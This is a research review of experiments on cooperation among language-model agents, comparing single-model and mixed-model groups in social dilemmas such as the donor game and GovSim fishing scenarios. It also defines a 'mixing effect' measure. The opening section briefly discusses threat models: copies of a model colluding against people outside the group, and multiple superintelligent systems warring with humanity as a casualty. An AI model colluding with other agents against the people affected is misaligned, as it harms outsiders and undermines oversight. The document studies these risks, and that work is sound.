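# Cooperation in Mixed-Model and Single-Model Populations of Language-Model Agents

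## The question, the games and how a mixing effect is measured

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude, reads a description of a situation and chooses what to do. People already use such agents to shop and negotiate for them, so agents working for different people increasingly meet. To find out how these meetings might go, researchers place groups of agents in social dilemmas, in which each agent does better by not cooperating, yet all do worse if nobody cooperates. Most of these experiments use a single-model population, in which every agent runs on a copy of the same model. A smaller number use a mixed-model population, whose agents run on two or more different models, often from rival developers. Only the underlying model counts, so five copies of one model with different personalities in their instructions still form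 a single-model population. The question is whether mixed-model populations sustain cooperation less well than single-model ones.

Whether agents cooperate differently when models are mixed matters to people who worry about AI risk. Much safety research tries to align a system, or make it reliably do what its user or developer wants. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that this cannot prevent conflict between agents whose users want incompatible things. They give the low-stakes example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. They add that developers build and test their systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact with one another. *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026) argues that a very capable system will probably cooperate badly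 if its developers treated the world as a fixed source of feedback, because deploying the system changes the world it has to act in. Testing a model only with copies of itself creates a related problem, because after release the model may spend much of its time interacting with other models.

Collusion is cooperation among agents that harms people outside the group. One proposed tradeoff is that using different systems instead of copies of one model may make collusion harder but conflict more likely. Copies share the same weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so they should find it easy to predict one another and act together, even against people. Different systems should find this harder, and one of them might expose or resist another. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* describes a proposal in which AI agents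 with partly different values check each other's extremes. *AI Pricing, Agent Heterogeneity, and Collusion* argues from economic theory that differences between sellers' pricing agents weaken collusion. But different systems may also have incompatible aims and little reason to trust one another. In *The polarity problem draft*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that several superintelligent systems could fall into long and ineffectual warfare with humanity as a civilian casualty, even if many of them were aligned.

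"Conflict" here means that agents with opposed aims harm one another or destroy value. Hammond and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any outcome among agents with partly shared interests that could be made better for one agent without making it worse for any other. Under their definition, but not the one used here, two agents who merely decline to help each other are in conflict.

### Four games

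In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) and *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) both use the classic payoffs. The first number in each cell is the payoff for the player whose choice labels the row.

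| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player earns more by defecting whatever the other player does: 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Yet two cooperators earn 3 each, while two defectors earn only 1 each. Experimenters usually repeat the game with the same partner so that a player can respond to a defection in the next round. Affonso uses ten rounds, and Lekeas and Stamatopoulos use fifty. If both players know which round is the last, a textbook argument still predicts defection in every round. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players defect there. Cooperating in the round before therefore can't secure cooperation in the last, so both defect in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

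In the donor game, one agent, the donor, can give up an amount c so that another agent, the recipient, gains a larger amount b. The partners then change, so the recipient can't repay the donor directly. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), the recipient gets twice what the donor gives up, so b = 2c. Everyone prospers if everyone gives, but an agent that accepts gifts and gives nothing does better still. Giving can survive through indirect reciprocity, which means helping those who have a record of helping others. A simple rule of this kind raises an agent's score when it gives, lowers it when it refuses, and has donors give only to recipients with a good enough score. Vallinder and Hughes cite the standard condition for this rule to withstand free riders, qb > c, where q is the probability that the donor knows the recipient's score. When b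 = 2c, donors must know the score more than half the time.

These two games are closely related. When two agents act as donors to each other at the same time, with c = 1 and b = 2, adding one point to every payoff gives the prisoner's dilemma used in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

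A public goods game extends the problem to a group. The three-player payoffs of Tewolde and colleagues are equivalent to a game in which each player has one point to keep or put in a pot, which grows by half and is then shared equally among all three. A contributed point returns only half a point to its owner, so an individual always does better by keeping it. Each player ends with 1.5 points if all three contribute and 1 point if nobody does. If only one player holds out, that player gets 2 points and the two contributors get 1 each. In a variant called the collective-risk dilemma, the pot has a target, and every member risks a loss if the group misses it. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) and *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) both use this variant.

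The last game concerns a common-pool resource, a shared stock that regrows after a moderate harvest and collapses after an excessive one. For example, suppose a lake holds at most 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains at the end of each month doubles, up to that limit. Starting with a full lake, five fishers can take 10 tonnes each every month indefinitely. If they take 12 each, 40 tonnes remain and grow to 80. The same catch in the second month leaves 20, which grow to 40, and in the third month the fishers empty the lake, leaving no fish to regrow. GovSim, a set of such scenarios by Piatti and colleagues, includes a lake, a common pasture and industrial pollution.

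All of these games are famous and very probably appear in language models' training data. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* gives this as one reason toy experiments are weak evidence about behaviour in real settings.

### Self-play and cross-play

Self-play pairs a model with a copy of itself, and cross-play pairs it with a different model. In self-play, each copy still gets its own prompt and collects its own points, so one can exploit the other.

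Affonso tested every pairing of 16 mostly cheaper models, with 16 pairings in self-play and 120 in cross-play. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos ran 12 cross-play pairings with four models. They counted A against B separately from B against A, and the order can matter because some of their games assign different preferences to the two seats. Tewolde and colleagues also tested every pairing among six models. In larger groups, cross-play means combining models within a group, for instance three agents on one model and two on another.

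### The mixing effect

A low level of cooperation in a mixed group proves little by itself, since one of the models might cooperate badly in any company. The comparison needs a prediction of what the mixed group would do if mixing made no difference. A natural choice is the average of the single-model results, with each model counting in proportion to its share of the group. The mixing effect M is the gap between the actual result and that average:

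M = Y(mixed) − (p₁Y₁ + p₂Y₂ + … + pₙYₙ)

Here Y(mixed) is the outcome of the mixed group, pᵢ is the share of its agents that run on model i, and Yᵢ is the outcome of a group made up entirely of model i. A negative M means that the mixed group did worse than the weighted average of the single-model groups. Experimenters report cooperation rates, payoffs or survival times in their own units, so this report introduces M to make their results comparable in kind. Ecologists have long used the same subtraction for plants. *Biodiversity effects under climate extremes intensify with aridity in grasslands* defines the "net biodiversity effect" as the yield of a mixed plot minus the sum of the single-species yields, each multiplied by the proportion of that species sown.

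The self-play and cross-play scores used to calculate a mixing effect must come from the same game with the same wording. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that the larger models cooperated without exception when the actions were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", but no longer did so when the labels were neutral. Affonso used neutral letters from the start, so a self-play score from one of these papers cannot serve as the baseline for a cross-play score from the other, even though the payoffs match.

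M compares a mixed group with the average of the single-model groups, not with the best of them. Suppose copies of model A cooperate 90 per cent of the time, copies of model B 30 per cent, and a half-and-half group 60 per cent. The mixed group cooperates 30 points less than A alone, but M is zero because 60 is exactly the average of 90 and 30. The drop comes only from replacing half of the good cooperators with poor ones. Ecologists also keep the two comparisons apart. *Short-time response of soil ecological stoichiometry on aboveground biomass under fertilizer application*, a study of Tibetan pasture, reserves the term "transgressive overyielding" for mixtures that beat their best single species. This stricter test suits a company that can choose one model for all its agents, but it has little bearing on a marketplace where every participant brings its own.

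M also depends on whether the outcome is joint points or the cooperation rate. Suppose one model always cooperates and another always defects in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game. The cooperative pair earns 6 points a round and the defecting pair earns 2, for an average of 4. When the two models meet, they earn a total of 5. M is therefore +1 in joint points, even though neither model has changed its behavior and the defector gets all 5 points. In cooperation rates, M is zero. Now suppose the cooperative model instead starts by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move. Over ten rounds against the defector it cooperates once, which is one of the pair's twenty moves. The average of the two self-play rates is still one half, so M in cooperation rates falls to −0.45.

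The straight average is an unreliable prediction when outcomes have a threshold. In the lake example, suppose that every agent on model A takes 8 tonnes a month and every agent on model B takes 14, or as much as the lake still holds, whatever the others do. A group scores 1 if the fish last a year and 0 if they do not.

| Agents on model B, out of five | Intended monthly catch (tonnes) | Actual score | Straight average | M |
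|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 46 | 1 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 52 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 58 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 64 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 70 | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |

No agent in this example reacts to any other, yet M goes from mildly positive to strongly negative when the second B agent is added. An experimenter who ran only one of these mixtures could report that diversity protects the lake or that it ruins it, depending on the mixture. Running several compositions shows where M drops sharply, and measuring each agent's own catch shows whether any agent changed its behaviour.

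Ecologists have debated this problem. Pillai and Gouhier (2018), in *Not even wrong*, argued that the average of single-species plots is too naive a baseline, and that the usual ways of dividing the effect among causes fail when the underlying relationships are nonlinear. They proposed predicting the results of richer mixtures from those of two-species mixtures. In their simulations, the average-based measure showed a benefit of diversity at every level, while the pairwise measure showed harm. Wagg and colleagues disputed the critique, and Pillai and Gouhier (2019) defended all of it in a reply with the same main title, *Not even wrong*. For agents, this suggests that M describes a gap, and that identifying the cause requires separate evidence.

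### Four ways in which mixing could matter

- Models bring different dispositions, so a policy that works among copies may fail among strangers: cooperation rates in Affonso's games ran from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent, and the models that Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, questioned disagreed over whether it is wrong to refuse help to someone with a bad reputation.
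- Where agents can talk, the messages of one model may move the others towards restraint or towards taking more.
- An agent that recognises its partner as similar to itself may reason, in an argument that Hammond and colleagues trace to Hofstadter and others, that the partner will probably make the same choice, and cooperate for that reason.
- Selection may favour some models over others, because users and developers drop agents that earn little and make more use of those that earn a lot.

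Selection changes the shares pᵢ while the experiment runs, so the formula should use the starting shares, just as ecologists use the proportions at sowing. If a group starts half A and half B and ends almost entirely B, M then includes the effects of B's takeover, most of which would be counted in the baseline if it were calculated from the final shares.

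## Single-model populations in the donor game and in evolving tournaments

Calculating a mixing effect requires single-model results as a baseline, and most of the research so far consists of such results. The best-known come from a donor game study that Vallinder and Hughes published in December 2024. They tested whether agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o could develop indirect reciprocity over several generations without a programmed reputation rule. Newer models have replaced all three, so the scores are now of historical interest, but the method still matters because later studies use similar ones.

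### Ten generations of a donor game

Twelve agents, all running on the same model, read the rules and each write a short strategy. Every agent starts with 10 units. In each round the program pairs the agents at random. One member of each pair, the donor, decides how much to give up, and the other receives twice that amount. Donors become recipients in the next round. After 12 rounds the six richest agents survive, and six newcomers on the same model read the survivors' strategies and final scores. The newcomers are prompted to modify these strategies into their own. The new group of twelve then plays, and the process continues for ten generations.

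Vallinder and Hughes tried to rule out three effects that could distort the result. Agents that receive in the last round end up richer, so each generation plays the game twice, with every agent receiving last in one of the two games, and the average score decides who survives. The agents don't know how many rounds there are, so they can't reason backwards from the last one. The pairings are meant to keep two agents from meeting twice and repaying each other directly. Some repeat meetings are unavoidable, because there are 12 rounds and each agent has only 11 possible partners, but donors get no list of their own earlier partners, so this probably matters little.

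Donors do get some information about the recipient's past. Under the simple scoring rule described earlier, donors help anyone with a good enough record of giving, so an agent that gives to everyone, free riders included, does just as well as one that refuses free riders. If these indiscriminate givers spread, free riders can come back and live off them. Theorists fix this by counting a refusal as justified when the recipient had a bad record, so that agents can refuse free riders without damaging their own reputation. To judge whether a refusal was justified, a donor has to know how the recipient's past partners had behaved. Vallinder and Hughes therefore show the donor the share of the recipient's holdings that it gave in the last round, the share that the recipient's partner had given in the round before, and the same information for one more step back.

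The scores need some interpretation because gifts compound. If every donor always gives everything, half the agents hold 30 units each after the first round and the other half hold nothing. The 30 units double in each of the next 11 rounds, to 61,440, so the average across all agents is 30,720, the maximum possible. If every donor gives the same smaller share in every round, the averages are as follows.

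| Share of holdings given in each round | Average final resources |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 20% | 37 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 80% | 5,413 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

Vallinder and Hughes plot their scores without listing them. In the 2025 conference version, the chart scales run to about 6,000 units for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 600 for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 40 for GPT-4o. Very roughly, these are the results we would expect if every agent gave 80 per cent of its resources in the best Claude runs, half in the best Gemini runs and a fifth in the best GPT-4o runs. The order of the models is clear, but a tenfold gap in final resources corresponds to a much smaller gap in generosity.

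Only Claude's average rose over the generations. GPT-4o's fell in all five of its runs, though only slightly in absolute terms, and several Gemini runs rose for a while and then crashed. Claude's five runs also varied widely, with three rising sharply and two failing to do so. First-generation agents gave an average of 50, 53 and 54 per cent in the three successful runs, and 44 and 47 per cent in the two failures. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society that starts below some threshold is bound to end in mutual defection. This is plausible, but with only five runs, the two with the lowest initial donations would also be the two failures one time in ten by chance alone.

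Claude did better partly because its agents gave more at the start, which raises everything that follows. Selection may also have helped. In Claude's best run, the survivors were more generous than the agents they outlasted in six of the ten generations, compared with two in GPT-4o's best run. Strategies also changed over the generations. One Claude agent in the first generation opened with a gift of 40 per cent and then matched the average of the chain it saw. An agent in the tenth generation opened with 62 per cent and used a lower rate for recipients who had given less than 24 per cent. GPT-4o's opening gift fell from 20 per cent to 6.

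A third possibility is that the models rewrite advice in a particular direction, whatever selection does. Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and GPT-4o's were often less so. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they can't rule this out, and the donor game had no control condition in which survivors were chosen at random. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) included such a control in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They had 20 agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 solve arithmetic problems, and replaced bankrupt agents with new ones whose instructions were rewritten copies of a successful agent's. When wrong answers cost money, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. In the control condition, which had no money and removed two agents at random each round, accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 per cent. With ten runs the second rise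 could be chance (p = 0.12 after correction), but rewriting alone may well account for a good part of the first.

In a variant of the donor game, donors could also spend some of their resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Claude's scores rose, Gemini's fell sharply and GPT-4o's barely changed. Gemini agents punished in 14 per cent of encounters, which explains their losses. Claude agents punished in only 0.06 per cent, or about four times across all five runs, which is too few for the punishments themselves to explain the higher scores. The threat of punishment may have raised the scores, or the difference may be due to chance, given how much the Claude runs vary.

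The ranking was more stable when Vallinder and Hughes changed the rules. With gifts multiplied by 1.5 or 3 instead of 2, Claude's cooperation still rose, Gemini's changed little and GPT-4o's fell. When donors could see only one step of the chain, Claude improved less and Gemini's modest gains disappeared. This suggests that both models used information about what recipients' partners had done, though perhaps only to judge how generous the population was overall.

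Vallinder and Hughes point out that each of these populations ran on a single model. Their study therefore shows that models differ, but not whether Claude agents would have stayed generous among GPT-4o agents, or whether GPT-4o agents would have learned generosity from them.

### Reputation in later experiments

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) changes how reputations spread by letting the recipient post a public message about the donor, in one of five tones ranging from praise to criticism. The game has no fixed end, and the donor in one round becomes a recipient in the next. Suppose agents value a unit in the next round at γ times a unit now, and refuse to give to known defectors. A donor then gives up c now to protect a future gift worth γb, so giving is worthwhile when γb ≥ c. Without the messages, nobody learns who gave, so a selfish agent has no reason to give.

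The models mostly followed this logic. Without messages, six of the eight models never gave, while GPT-4o Mini gave 36 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8 per cent. With messages, the rates ranged from 60 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 in reasoning mode. The agents also gave less and less to a planted agent that always defected. Most groups did better than two planted agents who defected, praised each other and slandered everyone else. But the planted agents followed a fixed script, and Zhu and colleagues report the eight models one at a time, so this is again a comparison of single-model groups.

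The reputation condition of Tewolde and colleagues, in which six models changed partners every round and saw records of each partner's past actions, comes closer to a mixed-model donor game. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 100 (everyone cooperates), joint payoffs across four games rose from 7 without records to 32 when players saw the partner's past rounds. When they also saw what the partner's earlier partners had done, payoffs rose only to 23. This seems to contradict Vallinder and Hughes, whose agents did better with a longer chain of such records, but the margins of error are 14 and 10 points, so the two conditions may not differ.

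More surprisingly, the agents cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record yet, the opposite of what indirect reciprocity should produce. In the separate *SODE* (2026) tests, both ordinary and reasoning models cooperated more with partners who had high public scores, so the failure probably depends on how the experimenter presents the record. The condition can't show the effect of mixing models, because Tewolde and colleagues ran no matching reputation groups made up of a single model.

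### A donor game that would test mixing

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a donor game in which strategies evolve among agents running on different models. The experiment would be simple to set up. It could use Vallinder and Hughes's rules, keep the prompts the same throughout, and fill the 12 places with two current models in ratios of 12:0, 9:3, 6:6, 3:9 and 0:12.

The outcome should be the share that agents give, because final resources would show a large mixing effect even if no agent changed its behaviour. Suppose agents on model A always give 80 per cent and agents on model B always give 20 per cent. The single-model groups end with average resources of 5,413 and 37, so the baseline for an even mixture is 2,725. The mixed group would end with an average of about 245, because many of A's gifts go to agents that pass little on. M is then about −2,480 when measured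 by final resources, but zero when measured by the average share given.

Inheritance is harder to design in a mixed population, because a newcomer's model and the advice it reads can come from different sources. Three versions of the experiment would separate their effects.

- Each newcomer runs on the same model as the agent it replaces, which keeps the ratio fixed, and reads only strategies written by its own model. If no agent on that model survived, it reads those of the model's best scorers.
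- The ratio stays fixed, but newcomers read the strategies of all six survivors, whichever model wrote them.
- Each newcomer reads all six strategies and takes its model from a randomly chosen survivor, so that a successful model can spread.

Comparing the first two versions would show what happens when a model inherits another model's strategy. For example, a new agent running on a stingy model might inherit advice to start by donating 62 per cent. If it donates that much, generosity can pass between models as text. If it donates only 20 per cent, the generosity depends on the model that wrote the advice and would be lost if that model were replaced. The third version adds selection among models, which is a separate question.

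Each version also needs a control like that of Pilgrim and colleagues, which picks survivors at random, to show which way each model's rewriting drifts. Five runs would be far too few. If 60 per cent of Claude-only societies become cooperative, as in the original sample, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 30 per cent requires about 40 runs per ratio. At the $10.21 that Vallinder and Hughes paid for a Claude run, this would cost about $400 per ratio.

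### Evolving prisoner's dilemmas

A second line of work uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies for the game instead of choosing move by move. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models: GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Each model writes 25 strategies for each of three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral), then turns them into Python code. The strategies play one another for 1,000 rounds per match, with the 5, 3, 1, 0 payoffs. An evolutionary simulation then starts with 12 agents. Each agent has one attitude and draws a random strategy with that attitude for every match. At each step, a copy of one agent replaces another, and agents that earn more are more likely to be copied. The simulation ends when all 12 agents share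 an attitude. If payoffs had no effect, an attitude's chance of taking over would equal its starting share, so one that starts with four agents would take over a third of the time.

The table gives the percentage of 500 simulations in which the aggressive attitude took over, for strategies written in response to a plain description of the game. "Noise" means each move has a 10 per cent chance of flipping.

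| Model | 4 of 12 start aggressive | The same, with noise | 8 of 12 start aggressive | The same, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 24 | 12 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 20 | 24 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 31 | 36 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 | 14 | 22 | 52 |
| If payoffs made no difference | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |

Aggressive agents do badly because agents with other strategies retaliate. With GPT-5.4 Mini, an aggressive agent earns between 1.02 and 1.08 points a round against any opponent. A cooperative agent earns 1.07 against an aggressive one, but 3.00 against another cooperator and 2.90 against a neutral agent. Averaged over the three kinds of opponent, aggressive agents earn less than half as much as cooperative ones. Noise weakens cooperation's advantage, since an agent can mistake another cooperator's accidental defection for a deliberate one and start a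 cycle of retaliation.

Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that newer models keep the cooperative bias of their predecessors, because the cooperative attitude won most often in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. The low rate of aggressive takeovers is better evidence than that count, because cooperative and neutral strategies cooperate with each other almost all the time, and which of the two wins is often close to chance. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they each won 49 per cent of the simulations in the first column. The wording of the request also matters. When Claude had to criticise and rewrite its own strategies, the aggressive ones earned 91 per cent as much as the cooperative ones, up from 61 per cent, and took over in 23 per cent of simulations, up from 2 per cent. All 500 simulations reuse the same 75 strategies, so running many simulations gives little information about what the model would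 write if asked again.

The comparison between models is also flawed because each developer's model wrote the code for its own strategies, so a model may look aggressive only because its code was badly written. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Not a Monolith*, removed this problem for four Chinese models by having GPT-5.4 Mini write all the code. With four aggressive agents at the start and no noise, aggression took over in 1 per cent of simulations for Qwen3-Max, 2 per cent for Kimi K2.5, 8 per cent for GLM-5.1 and 9 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The gap between the first two models and the last two remained when a different model rewrote a tenth of the code. The four models average 5 per cent, the same as the four Western models, so the developer seems to matter more than the country.

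Both papers mix strategies with different attitudes, but only within a single model, so cooperative Claude strategies meet aggressive Claude strategies but never Gemini ones. Zúñiga Bolívar names mixed populations as a next step in both papers. This should be easy, because he has released the strategies as programs along with the simulation code, and anyone could put two models' strategies into the same tournament without querying either model again. The noisy condition would be the most interesting, because cooperative strategies from different models may differ in how quickly they resume cooperating after an accidental defection.

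### Groups of up to 256 agents

Retaliation works well between two players because a player can direct it at the one who defected, but in a large anonymous group it hits everyone. Willis and three colleagues studied such groups in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. For each of three games (a public goods game, a collective-risk dilemma and a common-pool resource game), each model wrote 512 strategies under "collective" instructions, which put the group first, and 512 under "selfish" ones. The strategies received only the number of other players who had cooperated in the previous round, not their identities.

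In the main tests, the researchers again tested one model at a time and varied the proportion of selfish strategies in groups of 4 to 256 agents. In the public goods game, the joint payoff of the Claude and GPT groups collapsed when collective strategies fell to around 40 per cent of the group. Groups of selfish GPT strategies earned almost the lowest total possible. Gemini groups did well even when every strategy was selfish, because Gemini's selfish strategies were much more likely to cooperate in the first round. In the common-pool game, Gemini's advantage held only in small groups. With 64 agents, even a Gemini group of only collective strategies reached just half of the possible range.

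The collapse at 40 per cent resembles the lake example, where the outcome also changed suddenly with the composition of the group. The collective strategies are conditional. GPT's most typical one keeps contributing only while at least half the group does. The threshold differs between models. In a four-player test, Gemini's typical collective strategy resembled contributing only if all three others had just done so, while Claude's and GPT's were closer to contributing if at least one had. A single free rider could therefore make Gemini agents stop while Claude and GPT agents carried on. Such differences might well produce a mixing effect, but it would not show up in single-model groups.

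One part of the study does mix models. It simulates 512 users, each with one of the three models and one of the two attitudes. Users tend to copy others who earn more. The program forms random groups from the whole population, so the models play together. After 2,000 generations with groups of 64, selfish instructions dominated all three games, and total payoffs were 4 per cent of the possible range in the public goods game, 23 per cent in the collective-risk dilemma and 15 per cent in the common-pool game. With groups of four, they were 65, 57 and 91 per cent respectively.

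Group size explains the poor results better than mixing does. When half the users are collective, about one in sixteen random groups of four consists only of collective agents, and these groups earn enough for others to imitate them. A random group of 64 almost never consists only of collective agents. Group size may also be why cooperation survived in Zúñiga Bolívar's simulations, where agents meet in pairs, but not in these. The results should not be blamed on mixing, because the researchers did not run the same simulation with one model for comparison, and selfish GPT strategies can make cooperation collapse in a public goods game even when no other model is present.

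### Reasoning models as free riders

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) found that in public goods games, some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, free-ride on the contributions of others. If better reasoning generally made models less cooperative, progress in AI would tend to erode cooperation.

Later results suggest a narrower explanation. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models without reasoning also defect when they play a dilemma once and nothing rewards cooperation. The older GPT-4o was an exception. It free-rode in about 80 per cent of its public goods decisions but cooperated about half the time in the other games. In the donor game of Zhu and colleagues, the reasoning models gave nothing when no one could learn of it, and mostly refused when the game had a known end. When reputation made giving worthwhile,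 they gave between 69 and 100 per cent of the time. Reasoning models seem to follow the incentives more closely than ordinary chat models do.

GPT-4o Mini gives 36 per cent of the time without any reputation system. This does it no harm in a single-model group, where its copies give at the same rate, so such groups don't reveal that in a mixed group it would lose out to reasoning models that give nothing.

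## Mixed groups sharing a common resource

A few experiments, most of them small, have put different models into the same group in common-pool games. The earliest uses GovSim, a set of shared-resource scenarios that *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced for testing single-model groups.

The fishing scenario follows the earlier lake example, with five agents and a full stock of 100 tonnes. Each month, every agent privately chooses a catch. The program carries out all five choices at once and makes them public. The agents then talk freely before the remaining fish double. If the stock falls below 5 tonnes, the lake collapses and nobody can fish again. Otherwise the game stops after twelve months. The instructions explain these rules without urging greed or restraint. Survival time ranges from 1, for a group that empties the lake in the first month, to 12.

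A catch of 10 tonnes each is sustainable only when the lake is full. If the agents together take H tonnes from a stock of S, the rest grows to 2(S − H), which is at least S as long as H ≤ S/2. The group can therefore take up to half the stock and it will still recover, but 10 tonnes each is too much once the stock has fallen.

The agents fish before they talk, so a group can seriously deplete the stock before anyone can object. If k agents each take 20 tonnes in the first month and the rest take 10 each, the total catch is 50 + 10k. That leaves 50 − 10k tonnes, which grow to 100 − 20k.

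| Agents that take 20 tonnes in month one | Stock in month two (tonnes) | Catch per agent that keeps the stock there | Survival time if everyone takes 10 tonnes from month two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 12 |
| 1 | 80 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 60 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 40 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | none | 1 |

### Strong and weak models at one lake

In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) changed the program so that each agent could run on a different model. They combined GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, with either DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4-turbo. In single-model groups, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4-turbo kept the lake's fish stock from collapsing for 12 months in every run. With GPT-4o-mini, the stock lasted one month because each of the five agents took 20 tonnes.

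The table compares the mixed groups with the weighted average of the single-model groups. For a group of four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent, for example, that average is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 1 = 9.8 months.

| Group | Survival time (months) | Weighted average | Mixing effect M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 | 9.8 | +2.2 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 6.3 | 7.6 | −1.3 |
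| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | 5.4 | −4.4 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 1.3 | 3.2 | −1.9 |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 3.7 | 9.8 | −6.1 |

The +2.2 in the first row is as high as M can go, since no group can last longer than 12 months. Curvo and colleagues print the first conversation from one of these groups. The DeepSeek-V3 agents had each taken 10 tonnes, and the GPT-4o-mini agent had taken 20. One DeepSeek-V3 agent asked why, another proposed a limit of 10 tonnes per agent, and the GPT-4o-mini agent took 10 the next month.

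Two GPT-4o-mini agents also cut their catches after talking, but by then the lake had lost more fish. The three runs lasted 3 months, 4 months and the full year. With three or four GPT-4o-mini agents, the group usually emptied the lake before the agents could talk. The effect with four (−1.9) looks milder than with three (−4.4) only because the weighted average is lower with four. Both groups did about as badly as possible.

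The groups with three GPT-4o-mini agents did even worse than expected. Three agents taking 20 tonnes each should leave 40 tonnes for the second month, but the lake collapsed in the first month in every run. If the two DeepSeek-V3 agents took their usual 10 tonnes each, the GPT-4o-mini agents must have taken more than 75 tonnes in total, or over 25 each. They can't have been reacting to the DeepSeek-V3 agents, because no agent had yet seen another's catch or read a message. Part of the −4.4 may therefore come from unusually large first catches unrelated to mixing.

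### What the conversation did

Curvo and colleagues conclude that strong models can lead weaker ones to behave more sustainably. The drop from 20 tonnes to 10 after a conversation supports this, but the experiment has no comparison to show how much of it depends on the stronger model. Five GPT-4o-mini agents empty the lake before their first conversation, so it is unknown what they would agree on if fish remained. A further test could fix the first-month catches of five GPT-4o-mini agents, four at 10 tonnes and one at 20, and then let them talk. If they agreed on a sustainable limit, DeepSeek-V3 would have helped by catching less in the first month rather than by persuasion.

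GPT-4o-mini may also have lacked knowledge of how much it could safely take, more than a willingness to hold back. Piatti and colleagues tested a reminder that gives the most each agent can catch without the group shrinking the stock. The reminder is based on universalization, the moral idea of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. When Curvo and colleagues gave this reminder to five GPT-4o-mini agents, each took 10 tonnes a month and the group lasted the whole year. *Reproducibility Study*, a separate replication by Silverio and colleagues (2026), found that most of the benefit came from the number in the reminder and little from the moral principle. The DeepSeek-V3 agents supply such a number in the printed conversation.

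Conversation helps single-model groups too. When Piatti and colleagues stopped the four best models in their study from talking, overuse rose by 22 per cent. Nobody seems to have run GovSim's mixed groups without conversation, which would be the most direct test of whether messages between different models reduce overuse.

### Why GPT-4-turbo failed where DeepSeek-V3 succeeded

DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4-turbo both scored a perfect 12 in single-model groups. When the group included one GPT-4o-mini agent, DeepSeek-V3 still scored 12, but GPT-4-turbo dropped to 3.7. In both mixed groups, the GPT-4o-mini agent reduced its catch after the first conversation. Curvo and colleagues attribute the short runs to overfishing in the first month. But if GPT-4o-mini took its usual 20 tonnes that month, both groups would have begun the second month with about 80 tonnes, and the overfishing could not explain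 the difference in scores.

A better explanation is that, once the lake was depleted, GPT-4-turbo agents probably kept taking about 10 tonnes a month for too long, while DeepSeek-V3 agents adjusted their catch to the fish that were left. If every agent takes 10 tonnes a month from the second month on, the stock falls from 80 tonnes to 60 to 20, and the lake collapses in the fourth month, by which time the average agent has caught 36 tonnes. The GPT-4-turbo groups came close to this, lasting 3.7 months and catching 32 tonnes per agent. If every agent instead cuts back to 8 tonnes a month, the stock stays at 80 tonnes all year and the average agent catches 100. The DeepSeek-V3 groups lasted the year and caught 96 tonnes per agent.

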